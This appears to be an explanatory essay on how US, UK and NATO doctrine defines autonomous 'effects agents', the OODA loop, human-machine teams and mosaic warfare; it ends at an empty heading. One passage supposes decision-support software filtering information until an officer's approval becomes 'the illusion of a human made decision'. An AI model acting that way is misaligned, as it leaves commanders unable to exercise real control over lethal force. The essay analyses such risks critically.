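# Human and autonomous "effects agents": how military doctrine defines mixed human-machine teams

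## What is an "effects agent", and how does the decision loop work?

Armed forces increasingly describe a fight as a set of functions, namely sensing, deciding and acting. A soldier, a crewed vehicle, a robot or a piece of software may perform any of them. An "effects agent" is whatever does the acting, whether human or autonomous. The term belongs to a wider vocabulary for mixed teams of people and machines, much of which goes back to the "decision loop" that John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, began to describe in the 1970s.

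Suppose a radar picks up an uncrewed enemy vehicle heading for a bridge. An operator several kilometres away is steering it by radio. A howitzer crew within range could destroy it with a shell, a drone overhead could dive into it, or a jammer on a nearby hill could cut the radio link and stop it without damaging it.

The effect is the change the commander wants, in this case keeping a vehicle from reaching the bridge. The effector is the means that directly causes the effect, such as the shell, the drone's warhead or the jammer. The effects agent is whoever or whatever uses the effector. For the howitzer, the agent is the crew. For the drone, it may be the aircraft and its software. For the jammer, it is a human operator, unless the jammer runs itself.

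These three are interchangeable only up to a point. Smith (2005), in *Complexity, Networking, and Effects-Based Operations*, traced the consequences of a single firefight. An infantryman shoots at a sniper, and the direct effect is the sniper's death. The other insurgents in the building panic, which is an indirect effect, and then withdraw. Smith, a strategist at Boeing, warned that one action can set off a cascade of further effects that never repeats exactly. At the bridge, a shell would destroy the vehicle and might frighten villagers, while jamming would leave the vehicle intact for capture but might also silence friendly radios.

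The phrase "effects agent" appears to have no official source. Four web searches and one search of research preprints found no doctrine, concept or policy that uses it, though they may have missed one.

The nearest official term is the British word "effector". POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes a "digital targeting web" of linked military systems in which sensors detect threats, deciders analyse the information and choose a response, and effectors act on the decision. In one of its hypothetical cases, a ground radar detects a suspected tank, a drone confirms the position, and the system matches the target to the best weapon nearby, which could be friendly tanks, armed drones or artillery. "Effector" here covers a tank and its crew together. For mixed teams, it is more useful to have separate words for things that may make choices, such as a crew or a drone's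 software, and things that can't, such as a shell. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the UK's investment plan assigns £740 million to connecting sensors, deciders and effectors.

American writing also pairs "sensors and shooters". The term that sounds closest to "effects agent" is "effects grid", which comes from a think tank. Former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work proposed it in CNAS's *A Joint Warfighting Concept for Systems Warfare* (2020) as a name for the part of a battle network that acts.

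### Two meanings of "agent"

In engineering, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (2009) describes both people and robots this way. A person's sensors include eyes and ears, and their effectors include hands and legs, while a robot has cameras and range finders as sensors and its own body parts as effectors.

Software agents fit the same description. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as running without direct human intervention, responding to unforeseen changes, pursuing an objective without instructions on how to reach it, and communicating with people and other systems. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026) applies the term "agentic AI" to agents that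 use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to pursue complex goals with minimal supervision.

"Agent" in this sense has reached official American usage. In June 2026, as Richard and colleagues report, the US Department of War launched "Agent Network", in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. An agent that only proposes options is not an effects agent, since someone else must still act. The department's January 2026 AI strategy, in a passage that BABL AI's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* quotes, goes further and wants to develop agents for work from campaign planning to the kill chain. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. (A kill web lets many sensors, deciders and effectors combine for those steps.)

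In ethics and law, an agent is someone who can answer for their actions and whom a court or a superior may blame or punish. The howitzer crew are agents in this sense as well as the engineer's, while the drone is an agent only in the engineer's sense. Calling the drone an effects agent therefore doesn't determine who is to blame for a strike. Mixed teams make the ethical and legal sense harder to apply, because the choices that lead to a strike may come from several people and several machines. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* calls this "distributed agency" and treats it as a basic operational, ethical and legal challenge that a better screen layout could not fix.

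### Boyd's loop

Boyd was a US Air Force colonel who had flown F-86 fighters in Korea. Raska (2025) recounts in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* that Boyd first developed his ideas from dogfights and then extended them to whole campaigns. OODA stands for observe, orient, decide, act.

For example, the officer in charge of the howitzers observes a radar track and a message from a patrol. She orients by comparing them with what she already knows. The enemy sent an empty decoy down this road last week, but this vehicle is moving faster and has an escort, so it probably matters. She decides to fire a shell, and the crew acts. She then watches where the shell lands, and the loop starts again.

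Boyd's full diagram of the loop, in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, is more complicated than a ring of four equal steps taken in order. He labelled the decision "hypothesis" and the action "test", so the shell is partly a test of whether the officer read the situation correctly, and the result feeds back into what she observes next. Boyd also drew lines that skip the decision. *The OODA Loop and Lean*, which dates the sketch to June 1995, describes them as running from orientation straight to observation and to action. A practised crew facing a familiar threat does not stop to deliberate, because its orientation already governs where it looks and what it does.

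Orientation is how a person or group makes sense of the facts. Boyd said it depends on genetic heritage, cultural tradition, previous experience and unfolding circumstances. In *Organic Design for Command and Control*, a 1987 briefing that he revised until about 1991, he called it "the most important part of the O-O-D-A loop" because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. An officer who had never encountered a decoy would interpret the same radar track differently from one who had.

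Boyd's briefing began as a complaint about how the US military had responded to a run of failures, including the evacuation of Saigon and the abortive desert mission to rescue hostages in Iran. It had responded with more sensors, computers and satellites, all tied into one giant system. Boyd thought this missed the problem. In his view, people who have worked through the same varied situations together come to interpret events alike. They can then coordinate with few words and lose less time to confusion, and their superiors can leave them room to act. A force becomes quick because its members share this orientation, which faster hardware does not supply.

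### How the loop became a race

Boyd wanted to be quicker than the enemy, and this was the part of his thinking that spread most widely. In *A Critique of the Boyd Theory*, Polk found that most of the US services took the four-step model into doctrine simply to describe how command works, while the Marine Corps accepted more of the theory behind it. Even so, General Charles Krulak, a Marine commandant quoted in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, emphasised speed when he summed up Boyd's lesson as "compressing time, using time as an ally".

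Later schemes combine orientation with other functions. The British triad of sensors, deciders and effectors assigns it to the deciders. NATO's version, as Richard and colleagues describe it, runs from collecting through decision-making to effecting, with a connecting function in the middle. CNAS puts observation in a sensor grid, sense-making and decision together in a command and intelligence grid, and action in an effects grid. It measures success largely by tempo relative to the enemy, and by that measure a person in the middle can look like a delay. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that a cycle that waits for a person's decision can never reach machine speed, even if better tools help that person decide sooner.

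White (2026), of the US Army War College, extrapolates the trend to a two-step loop, "predict-act". Observation and orientation merge into recognition, recognition becomes anticipation, and finally anticipation and decision merge into prediction. The machine acts when its confidence in a forecast crosses a threshold, and the human's role is to set that threshold in advance.

The main objection is that a fast loop built on a wrong orientation just produces mistakes sooner. *Speed versus Quickness* describes a hypothetical contest in which side B has inherently faster loops, but side A controls the pace and shape of the fight because it understands B better than B understands A. On this reading, Boyd would call A the quicker side. The example proves nothing about real battles, but it shows that quickness in Boyd's sense is different from the number of cycles per minute.

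Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, adds that a quick decision may be bad or badly timed, and that talk of "outpacing" an enemy's loop assumes the enemy thinks the way we do. Daniels also cites a 2020 RAND wargame in which machine-speed decisions sped up escalation and the machines responded poorly to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. Raska worries that a machine whose orientation comes from past data may make sense of events faster and still add a new layer of confusion. A reader's reply beneath White's article argues that merging the first two steps into "recognition" gives a commander better-curated observation and may bypass orientation altogether.

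The interpretation based on speed is right about some fights. White's examples of predict-act include the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which calculate where an incoming threat will be and fire automatically. In those cases, seconds matter, the threats resemble one another, and people did the orienting in advance when they set the conditions for firing. The interpretation is much weaker when an enemy can feed the sensors false information, or when the task is to judge what a movement means. White concedes this and compares the danger to the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another erased about a trillion dollars in minutes.

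### Command, control and who decides

Boyd treated his loop as the command and control loop. US forces define command and control as the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. Richard and colleagues read this definition as not specifying who performs each function or how, which lets an analyst describe software taking over a staff officer's job without first settling whether doctrine allows it. The definition does, however, still require a designated commander to be in charge.

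In *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?*, Kott and Alberts (2017) distinguished command, which sets the purpose and limits of an action, from control, which adjusts the action as conditions change. They expected machines to be better at control, where speed and volume of information matter, than at the negotiating and trust-building that command involves. They also proposed a task that the decision loop doesn't cover, which is allocating decision rights (the authority to make a particular kind of choice) among people and machines. Whoever designs the organisation has to do this because, they wrote, some machines need to be treated as "entities with decision-making responsibilities".

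Boyd's OODA loop cannot show that allocation because it models a single decision-maker. Richard and colleagues criticize both it and NATO's cycle for omitting the limits of anyone's authority and the exchanges between levels of command. A software agent that picks which sources to query has already gained a decision right, even if nobody decided to grant it, because its choice determines what information the commander has to reason about.

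### Automation and autonomy

Automation means performing a narrow, fixed task, such as holding the drone over the road at a set altitude against the wind. Autonomy means choosing among actions to reach a goal in changing conditions. If the vehicle turns off into a wood, the drone's software acts autonomously when it works out where to search and which way to approach.

CNAS takes two descriptions of autonomy from a 2015 US joint concept. The first is the independence that people grant a unit or system for a given task. The second is a machine's ability to understand its situation and to generate and select courses of action. A machine can have either without the other, as when a capable drone is not allowed to choose its target, or a hurried commander allows a drone to do so when it lacks the ability. CNAS also distinguishes autonomy "at rest", in planning and advisory software, from autonomy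 "in motion", in robots and vehicles.

A machine can also be only partly automated. Richard and colleagues cite human-factors researchers who divide the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A system can do nearly all the work of acquiring information without selecting any actions.

### Doctrine, concepts, policy and law

Statements about what machines may do in a fight come from documents of very different authority.

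Doctrine describes how forces are currently taught to fight. Since January 2019, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff have described joint doctrine as "official advice" and the commander's judgment as paramount in all situations, so it is less binding than outsiders tend to assume. Doctrine also relies on experience, and Drohan (2020) complained that this makes it slow to recognise AI as an actor in its own right.

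A concept is an idea for a future force. POST gives the British description, an "intellectual starting point for solving an operational problem". TRADOC's *U.S. Army Functional Concept for Fires 2016-2028* (2010) was also a starting point for discussion, wargames and experiments. The CNAS paper is more preliminary, since it is an outsider's proposal for a concept aimed at about 2040.

Policy is an instruction from a government or ministry that its own people must follow until the government changes it. One example is the UK's policy of "meaningful human control" over AI-enabled systems. Law overrides policy and also binds the ministry. POST notes that no international law explicitly mentions AI in war, but the general rules that limit the effects of armed conflict and protect civilians apply regardless of the weapon.

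A concept paper may describe a drone that finds and strikes the vehicle at the bridge with nobody watching. But an officer who wants to use such a drone today needs law and policy to permit it, and will look to doctrine for advice on how to use it.

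## How do armed forces define a human-machine team?

American, British and NATO writers mostly explain what a human-machine team is for, and say much less about who or what belongs to it. A howitzer crew and the officer directing them are clearly members of a team. A drone that searches a wood for a vehicle on its own may be a member too. It is harder to decide whether to count a jammer that transmits only when someone switches it on, or a target-ranking program on the officer's laptop, which has no physical body.

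Whether the ranking program counts as a team member or as equipment affects how a force prepares. If it is a member, the officer should practise with it before the battle and learn where it goes wrong, as she would with a new sergeant. If it is equipment, a manual and a short course may be enough.

### The US Air Force's doctrine note

*Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 8 April 2025, makes human-machine teaming the US Air Force's approach to AI as a whole. The term should therefore cover a staff officer using planning software as well as a pilot flying alongside drones. The note leaves "military discretion" with Airmen, the service's word for its own people, and ties the level of human judgment to risk. By that rule, software that sorts weather reports could run with little attention, while software that proposes where to drop a bomb would need much more.

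The note also lists three common categories for the human role, without endorsing them. With a person in the loop, the machine cannot act until someone approves. With a person on the loop, it acts unless someone vetoes it. With people out of the loop, it acts without anyone being able to approve or veto. If the drone over the road found the vehicle, it would wait for its operator's approval in the first case, warn that it will strike in ten seconds unless the operator cancels in the second, and strike with no chance for anyone to stop it in the third.

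Not endorsing the categories fits the emphasis on risk, because each category fixes the person's role in advance, whereas risk changes with the target and the surroundings. The categories also describe single actions better than whole machines. A drone may steer round a tree without a person's approval but still need it to dive. Saying that the drone "has a human in the loop" doesn't specify what the human approves, which is the most important detail.

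Some people in the service's schools want something firmer. Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* summarises a 2025 thesis in which Michael Brode argues that military platforms must keep a "man-in-the-loop" to complete the kill chain. He also argues that an operator's trust should match the system's reliability and the environment it is working in. The thesis is not binding, and the American rules on human judgment that are binding are in policy rather than doctrine.

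### The British definition

The British definition is older and very broad. It comes from *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18), which the UK Ministry of Defence's concepts and doctrine centre issued in May 2018 to guide the design of forces out to 2035. The foreword describes human-machine teams as "the effective integration of humans and machines into our war fighting systems". The main chapter adds AI and robotics to this description and gives the team's purpose as outperforming opponents. The glossary defines "automated system" and "autonomous system" but not "human-machine team".

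Read literally, this definition covers almost any combination of human and machine. A gunner and a computerised sight would qualify, because they are a human and a machine effectively integrated in a war fighting system. The definition sets no minimum for what the machine must do and does not require it to respond to the person.

The rest of the note rejects the habit of automating whatever engineers can and leaving the rest to people, because it expects the resulting systems to be cheap but less resilient and less effective. It says planners should start from what people and machines each do well. Its rule of thumb is that a task suits a machine if someone can write it down as clear rules, measures and features to recognise. The mental effort a task takes is a poor guide, since accounting has proved easier to automate than waiting on tables. During an assault in a town, a soldier has to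 tell whether a figure with a gun is a combatant or a child who has picked it up, and may have to climb a rope or shift debris to get there. The note expects machines to take over such roles last.

To show why teams matter, they cite American air defence accidents and a 2005 chess tournament. The lesson they take from the accidents is that people properly integrated into the system could have guarded against catastrophic error. The tournament allowed any combination of people and computers, and two American amateurs with three computers won it against grandmasters and more powerful machines. The grandmaster Garry Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine could beat a strong player with a machine if the weak player had a better process. One tournament, in a game with fixed rules and no hidden pieces, is weak evidence for a theory of war, but it does support the narrower point that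 how team members work together can matter more than how good each of them is.

The number of machines one person can work with depends on the task and on how the machines are presented. In British trials in 2016, operators could monitor four video feeds from circling drones, but flying a single aircraft through difficult terrain under threat took an operator's full attention. In other trials, operators controlled swarms of 80 or more drones when the whole swarm appeared to them as one entity, so a swarm may count as a single member of the team.

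Membership is also temporary. The authors want a flexible pool of machines that many people can call on. Whoever understands the situation best takes control of the machine best suited to the task and releases the ones they don't need. Someone on watch in an operations room might, with permission, briefly borrow a drone's camera to point its pilot towards a target, but could not fly the aircraft. Here the authors call the machines "assets" and "tools". Elsewhere they want troops to "train and grow with our AI assistants", so that each machine adapts to the people it works with. These two ideas conflict a little, because a machine that has adapted to one officer may suit the next user less well.

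People keep authority throughout. The authors write that risk "will remain a human responsibility", and they want operators to be able to give a machine more freedom on low-risk tasks and take it back when a situation becomes ambiguous. They also identify two ways a person could hold authority in name only. Software might filter information until only one choice looks rational, creating "the illusion of a human made decision", so an officer in the loop may approve a strike without having had a real alternative. People who only monitor a system also stop paying attention and are slow to grasp what is happening when they have to step in, so an officer on the loop may realize too late that she needs to use her veto.

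### Machines that augment, work in parallel and supersede

The 2018 note describes three overlapping phases in which machines would enter the force. In the first, they would augment existing forces. People would operate most of them remotely, and software would handle narrow jobs such as recognising faces, so commanders could keep their units and methods largely as they were. In the second, machines would work in parallel with older equipment as "peer capabilities". Examples include decision-support software and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it.

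Finally, machines would replace some older equipment. An uncrewed combat aircraft might outfight a crewed one by reacting faster than any pilot. Heavy armour might become useless if swarms of cheap drones destroyed the tankers that bring its fuel. The paper gives no dates. It describes progress as probably exponential, which would make the timing impossible to predict with any confidence.

Their model was the way aircraft displaced battleships. In the First World War, aircraft scouted for battleships and helped direct their guns. By 1941 aircraft carriers dominated war at sea, even though navies had spent most of their money between the wars on making battleships bigger, faster and better armoured. The example illustrates the sequence well but can't show how likely it is, because the authors picked a newcomer that won.

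The terms "peer" and "supersede" compare machines with other equipment, and none of the phases involves a machine becoming an officer's equal or replacing one. People still lose places in the team as the phases progress, because pilots whose aircraft become obsolete no longer have aircraft to fly.

The authors also limited their forecast to narrow AI, software built for specific tasks, and wrote that their assumptions would fail if machines approached the ability to do everything a human brain can do. Today's general-purpose language models fit neither description well. The note's claims about what machines are bad at therefore need to be treated with caution, but its account of how to divide work in a team depends less on the state of the technology.

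### When is a member "autonomous"?

British terminology defines single machines more exactly than teams. The 2018 glossary distinguishes automation from autonomy partly by predictability. Anyone who knows an automated system's rules can predict its output. The glossary describes an autonomous system as able to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and not dependent on human oversight, although a person may still oversee it. The system's overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

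In an annex, the UK Ministry of Defence conceded that people use "autonomous" in incompatible ways. Engineers and soldiers often apply it to any machine that can finish its task without continuous control, which can include a landmine. In ethical and legal debates the word suggests agency, so no machine qualifies. The ministry found it more useful to ask how much autonomy a machine has for a given task than to classify it as autonomous or not.

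The choice of meaning affects which weapons count as autonomous. The ministry stated in 2017 that it did not operate, and did not plan to develop, lethal autonomous weapons, while accepting that the Phalanx gun is "very highly automated". Under the landmine standard, the Phalanx would probably count as autonomous, which would make the statement false. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, treats a fully automated task as an autonomous one. This removes the distinction between automated and autonomous that the British position depends on.

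A loose definition can also cause trouble once it becomes law. The ministry cites Nevada, where legislators first defined autonomous vehicles as those that substitute AI for human decision-making. The definition unintentionally covered ordinary modern cars with anti-lock brakes and crash avoidance, and the legislators soon repealed it.

### A scale from human to machine

*Decision-making*, a UK Government note from May 2024, describes the human-machine team in terms of its decisions rather than its members. Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle wrote it as the fourth of five papers introducing a later concept on command and control. The ministry released the papers unedited, so this one is closer to a discussion paper than a settled position.

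Walker and Smeddle place decisions on a continuous scale. At one end, people decide alone, using training, experience and intuition. In the middle, people supply the context, goals and limits, while machines process data, find patterns and make recommendations. At the other end, the machine controls everything from collecting the data to carrying out the action. Where a decision falls depends on the situation, the time and information available, the technology, the law, the risk and how much people trust the machine.

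Decisions within one team can fall at different points on this scale, so a single label for the whole team would hide the differences between them. At the bridge, the officer might decide alone that the crossing is worth defending, then use the ranking program to choose between a shell and the drone. The drone's software might then work out by itself how to fly around a hill.

The scale is less clear at its fully autonomous end. Walker and Smeddle divide fully autonomous decision-making into levels, from machines that follow predefined rules at the bottom to machines that improve themselves at the top. But the British glossary calls a machine that follows predefined rules "automated". The scale also mixes how much freedom people give a machine with how capable it is, while CNAS separates these in its two descriptions of autonomy.

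Walker and Smeddle also differ from the glossary on understanding. They hold that current AI cannot understand in the way that people do, whereas the glossary requires an autonomous system to understand higher-level intent. Read literally, the two together would mean that no autonomous system exists yet. The glossary's "understand" is more sensibly read as a description of behaviour. In this sense, the drone understands an instruction to keep vehicles off the bridge if it acts appropriately in circumstances that nobody listed for it.

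Walker and Smeddle also expect trust to grow as machines prove accurate, "inevitably leading to increased autonomy". Under the Air Force's rule, greater trust would not always lead to more autonomy. A program might rank thousands of supply requests correctly and earn everyone's trust, but that record would still be a poor reason to let it choose targets, where a mistake does far more harm. The British scale includes risk, but only as one of several factors.

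### What has replaced the British notes

As of May 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence still listed the 2018 note as guidance, unchanged since a small editorial correction three days after publication. It has withdrawn the 2017 companion note, *Future of Command and Control*. According to the ministry's *Defence Futures* page, the centre that wrote the 2018 note became Defence Futures in 2024 and, after a later reform, Defence Futures and Force Design.

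The UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (September 2025) is the nearest thing to an update. It is a concept meant to guide work until about 2030, and it lists both the 2018 note and Walker and Smeddle's paper among the documents that underpin it. The concept uses the term "human-machine teaming" without a new definition but is firmer about authority. The ministry writes that AI agents should enhance human thinking while "a person maintains overall control and accountability". It calls leaving military decisions to autonomous systems alone an "unlikely (and unwanted)" legal outcome.

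The ministry expects algorithms to take over some command and control activities and AI to largely replace human effort in others, so humans could still keep overall control with a smaller staff. It also proposes three kinds of software to work with the remaining staff. One would assess how the parties to a crisis are likely to behave. Another would suggest the conditions a force must create to reach its goal. A third would follow the staff's planning conversations, record their reasoning, look for inconsistencies and interject.

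The program that interjects comes closest to the everyday idea of a teammate because it might interrupt a meeting, unprompted, to flag a contradiction in a colonel's plan. The ranking program on the officer's laptop responds only when she queries it. The interjecting program is still a proposal, based on research that suggests developers could plausibly build such tools. It would need good speech-to-text software.

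The ministry uses NATO's definition of command as authority "vested in a member of the armed forces". Under this definition, such a program cannot command, however active it becomes, though a commander might treat it as something like a subordinate.

The same concept is much more precise about teams of organisations. It sets out six degrees of integration with partners: coexistence, consultation, deconfliction, coordination, cooperation and coalition. These range from organisations merely knowing of each other to partners handing a defined part of their authority to a single body. The ministry offers no similar scale for a person and a machine. One would be useful, because a drone that stays out of a helicopter's way is only deconflicting with it, and most people would hesitate to call that teamwork.

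### NATO's vocabulary

NATO uses several terms for the same broad idea. In its Alliance Digital Strategy, which looks ahead to 2035, NATO (2026) aims for "data-driven, human-machine collaboration" but does not define the phrase where it states this vision. NATO's own bodies must work towards the strategy. Member states are strongly advised to do so, and must do so when they join the shared networks for NATO-led operations.

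NATO lists a "shared understanding and characterisation" of autonomous systems as an outcome for its members to reach, which suggests that they have not yet agreed on what an autonomous system is. The same list includes managing different levels of autonomy together, which will be awkward if one ally calls a drone autonomous and another considers it only automated.

NATO researchers describe human-machine teaming more practically. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* presents it as an approach in which designers allocate functions between human and AI agents to meet aims such as performance, resilience, safety, legality and ethical commitments. This is close to the British idea of dividing work by strengths, but improves on it by including legality and ethics among the reasons for giving a function to a person, even if a machine might be better at it. NATO's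 research organisation followed in January 2026 with a report on meaningful human control of military AI (GovConExec, 2026).

Two NATO Centres of Excellence, specialist bodies that advise the alliance, go furthest in treating machines as colleagues. *Advancing Human–Machine Teaming* (2025), from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) in Germany, describes people and intelligent systems working together "as cognitive teammates". It introduces a study by Saylam, Bakx and colleagues in *Finding Pathways for Human-Machine Teaming in Command and Control*, which the JAPCC produced with NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence. The researchers reviewed literature and doctrine, examined cases including the American Project Maven and Ukraine's Delta system, and interviewed specialists from the command and control centre.

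Saylam and colleagues warn that people may lose skills as they rely on automation, and that joint decisions need to preserve different ways of thinking. The interviewees came from one of the two centres behind the study, so their views are better evidence of how NATO specialists think of teaming than of whether it works.

### Collaboration, teaming and members without bodies

Whether software could be a member of a human-machine team was once an open question in the United States. The Atlantic Council's *Battlefield Applications for HMT* (2023), which followed months of workshops and interviews with defence specialists, urged the Department of Defense to widen its definitions to include AI agents with no physical form, such as decision-support software. It used "human-machine teaming" to cover both people working with AI that exists only as software and operators working with uncrewed vehicles,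 which soldiers often call manned-unmanned teaming.

The UK Ministry of Defence had already taken the wider view in 2018. It expected AI in headquarters and cyber operations to become increasingly common and important, although it observed that people usually picture robots on a battlefield. All three examples of AI tools in its 2025 concept are software for headquarters staff.

The wider definition, which includes software, seems right. The ranking program is nowhere near the bridge, but if it puts the wrong vehicle at the top of the list, the howitzer crew may fire at that vehicle. A definition limited to physical machines would include the drone that carries out the mistake but not the software that caused it. The two kinds of member need different handling, though. People usually notice when a drone crashes into a helicopter or loses its radio link, but they may miss a bad ranking because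 it can look exactly like a good one.

Some analysts reserve "teaming" for a closer relationship than collaboration. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, is about "interdependent" teams, in which people and machines rely on one another. Tielman (2025) observes in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* that people and intelligent machines already collaborate on complex tasks, but that significant challenges remain before machines can be effective teammates.

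NATO C2COE's *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026), which came out of a workshop at the command and control centre, has a similar idea of "true teaming". It lists culture, trust, training and knowledge of the systems as the essential conditions, all of which depend more on the people and their organisation than on the machine.

If the officer asks the program for a ranked list and reads it, the two are collaborating. Teaming in the stricter sense would require each to adjust to the other. The program might detect that she is dealing with three attacks at once and take over the routine reports, a capability the 2018 British note called for in future systems. She would know that the program confuses farm vehicles with armoured ones in poor light, and would check those cases herself. Official documents rarely make this distinction. NATO's strategy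 uses "collaboration" where its centres of excellence use "teaming", and neither term seems meant to exclude the other.

### Is "team" the right word?

One argument against calling a machine a "teammate" is that it lacks what a teammate normally has, a shared purpose and the ability to answer for their part in the result. The British ministry accepted in 2018 that no machine has ethical or legal autonomy and that every machine acts because some person started it. Walker and Smeddle add that machines often can't explain their decisions, and cite researchers who think learning machines only give users a false impression of understanding. Calling them "teammates" could strengthen that impression.

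It may also invite the wrong kind of trust. Walker and Smeddle take their definition of trust in human-machine teams from a 1995 article about organisations, in which one party accepts being vulnerable to another because it expects the other to do something important. Colleagues base that expectation partly on what they know about each other's motives and sense of duty. A drone has neither, so its operator can only go on its reliability, which may collapse without warning when conditions change. According to the 2018 note, complex automated systems also tend to fail all at once instead of getting gradually worse.

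In a case from Air University's collection, faulty sensor data caused an aircraft to issue repeated automatic nose-down commands and contradictory warnings that the pilots had never learned to understand or override. Beers, who studied the accident, argues that designers should not let aircraft secretly override human control, and should not rely on people to perform perfectly in a crisis to make up for preventable flaws.

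Defenders of the word "team" can draw the opposite lesson from the same accident. The sensor, the software, the warnings and the pilots' training all contributed, and testing each one separately could have missed how they would combine. The word "team" encourages designers to consider how the parts work together. For the same reason, the British paper warns against automating everything possible and leaving people with the remainder. The word also doesn't have to imply equality. A police dog and its handler are a team because they train together and depend on each other, but nobody holds the dog responsible for an unlawful arrest.

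This reply is convincing about design and training, but it doesn't help with responsibility, because a phrase such as "the team decided to strike" hides which person approved the strike, or whether any person did. The official documents seem to be written with this problem in mind. They use the language of partnership freely, but generally name people when discussing authority.

| Document | Who can be a member | Tool or teammate? | Who keeps authority |
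|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Air Force, doctrine note, April 2025 | Airmen and AI | Teaming is the official approach to AI | Airmen, who keep "military discretion" |
| UK Ministry of Defence, concept note, May 2018 | People, robots and software | Both: "tools" and "assets", but also "AI assistants" and parts of a team | People, who remain responsible for risk |
| Walker and Smeddle, information note, May 2024 | People and machines, including software | Collaborators with different strengths | Varies along the scale; at the far end, the machine decides alone |
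| UK Ministry of Defence, capability concept, September 2025 | People and AI agents | Both: "tools", but also agents that team with people | A person, who keeps overall control and accountability |
| NATO, digital strategy, January 2026 | Not defined | "Collaboration" | By implication, leaders and troops whom AI supports |
| JAPCC and its partner centre, study, November 2025 | People and intelligent systems | "Cognitive teammates" | By implication, people, whose accountability technology should not erode |

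## How can a step in the decision loop pass from a person to a machine?

A team can hand a step to a machine only after someone has separated that step from the rest of the work. Engineers call this separation functional decomposition. They list what a platform, such as a strike fighter, does in a fight. The radar finds a target, the pilot decides whether to attack it, and a missile carries out the attack. One aircraft contains all three functions, so an enemy who shoots it down removes all three.

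Next, the engineers treat each function as a node, a point in a network that receives one kind of message and sends another. The sensing node receives radar echoes and sends a track, a running estimate of an object's position and heading. The deciding node receives a track and sends an order. The acting node receives an order and produces an effect. Once the engineers have fixed the format of the messages, anything with the right input and output can serve as a node. A radar on a ship could supply the track, a launcher on the ground could supply the missile, and a program that turns tracks into orders could take the pilot's place.

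*Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) describes a fighter split into parts, in which the pilot still decides while drones carry the sensors and jammers and separate missiles carry out the strikes. Splitting up the aircraft doesn't alone give a machine any decisions. But a diagram of that force shows the pilot as one slot among several, which may lead a reader to ask what else could fill it.

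### From platforms to tiles

The US Navy had already separated sensing from shooting in the 1990s. Its Cooperative Engagement Capability combined sensor data from several ships, so that one ship could fire at a target beyond its own line of sight. Alberts (2017), in *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy*, describes this system as an early working case of network-centric warfare. Two American writers had set out that idea in 1998 as a "shift in focus from the platform to the network". It rested on the linked hypotheses that better networks would lead units to share more information, that sharing would give them a common picture, and that units with a common picture would coordinate among themselves and fight more effectively.

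The sources disagree about who makes the decisions in network-centric warfare. Clark and colleagues describe it as centralising decisions, because it relied on a commander who could see a whole theatre of war and talk to every unit in it. Alberts, who co-wrote a founding book on the subject, emphasises units that synchronise themselves. The same network can support either approach, since a headquarters that sees more can also interfere more. Clark and colleagues also object that an enemy will jam the links, and that a force that needs all of them will stop working properly. This objection applies to both approaches.

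Mosaic warfare is the answer to that problem from DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. Burns, who directed its Strategic Technology Office until 2018, coined the term with his deputy Dan Patt, who later co-wrote *Mosaic Warfare*. *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018) reports that Burns compared existing weapons to jigsaw pieces, each engineered to fit one place in one picture. He wanted weapons to work like mosaic tiles, which a commander could arrange in many ways and replace when the enemy destroyed some. In one of his examples, a ground robot moving ahead of the main force spots a tank and sends back its coordinates, and a launcher far behind destroys it. Burns said the US Army could not do this at the time, partly because its interfaces did not carry that kind of information. The two most advanced American fighters, the F-22 and F-35A, could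 not share data without giving up some stealth.

According to Patt, if a commander could unbundle the functions of the decision loop, every sensor could connect to everything able to decide, and then to anything able to act. An enemy would face thousands of possible combinations, and the force would still have options after losing some of its parts. His wording leaves open whether the thing that decides is a person.

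*Distributed Kill Chains*, written by O'Donoughue, McBirney and Persons for the research organisation RAND, describes the four stages in which DARPA expected to reach full mosaic warfare. In the first, engineers join existing systems by hand into a distributed kill chain, which reaches further than a single platform but takes a long time to build. In the second, they prepare systems for several configurations in advance. In the third, an adaptive kill web, commanders choose from a playbook of such configurations before a mission, with some automated help. In the fourth, full mosaic warfare, commanders compose new webs during a campaign. O'Donoughue and colleagues list an existing programme as an example of each of the first two stages, but none for the last two.

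One remaining problem with the final stage, according to O'Donoughue and colleagues, is that human decision-makers limit its scale. This creates pressure to automate, because adding cheap sensors and effectors multiplies the possible combinations while the number of officers who can choose among them stays about the same. O'Donoughue and colleagues also compare a mosaic force to the human immune system, and liken a force that attacks its own side to an autoimmune disorder.

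Britain's digital targeting web has a similar aim, which a defence official described to Janes as connecting any sensor to a full range of effectors. The UK Ministry of Defence promises more than £1 billion for it in *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*, and Army Technology gives the target date as 2027. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* casts doubt on the schedule, citing complicated organisation, procurement, funding and a shortage of ways to measure results.

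### Human command and machine control

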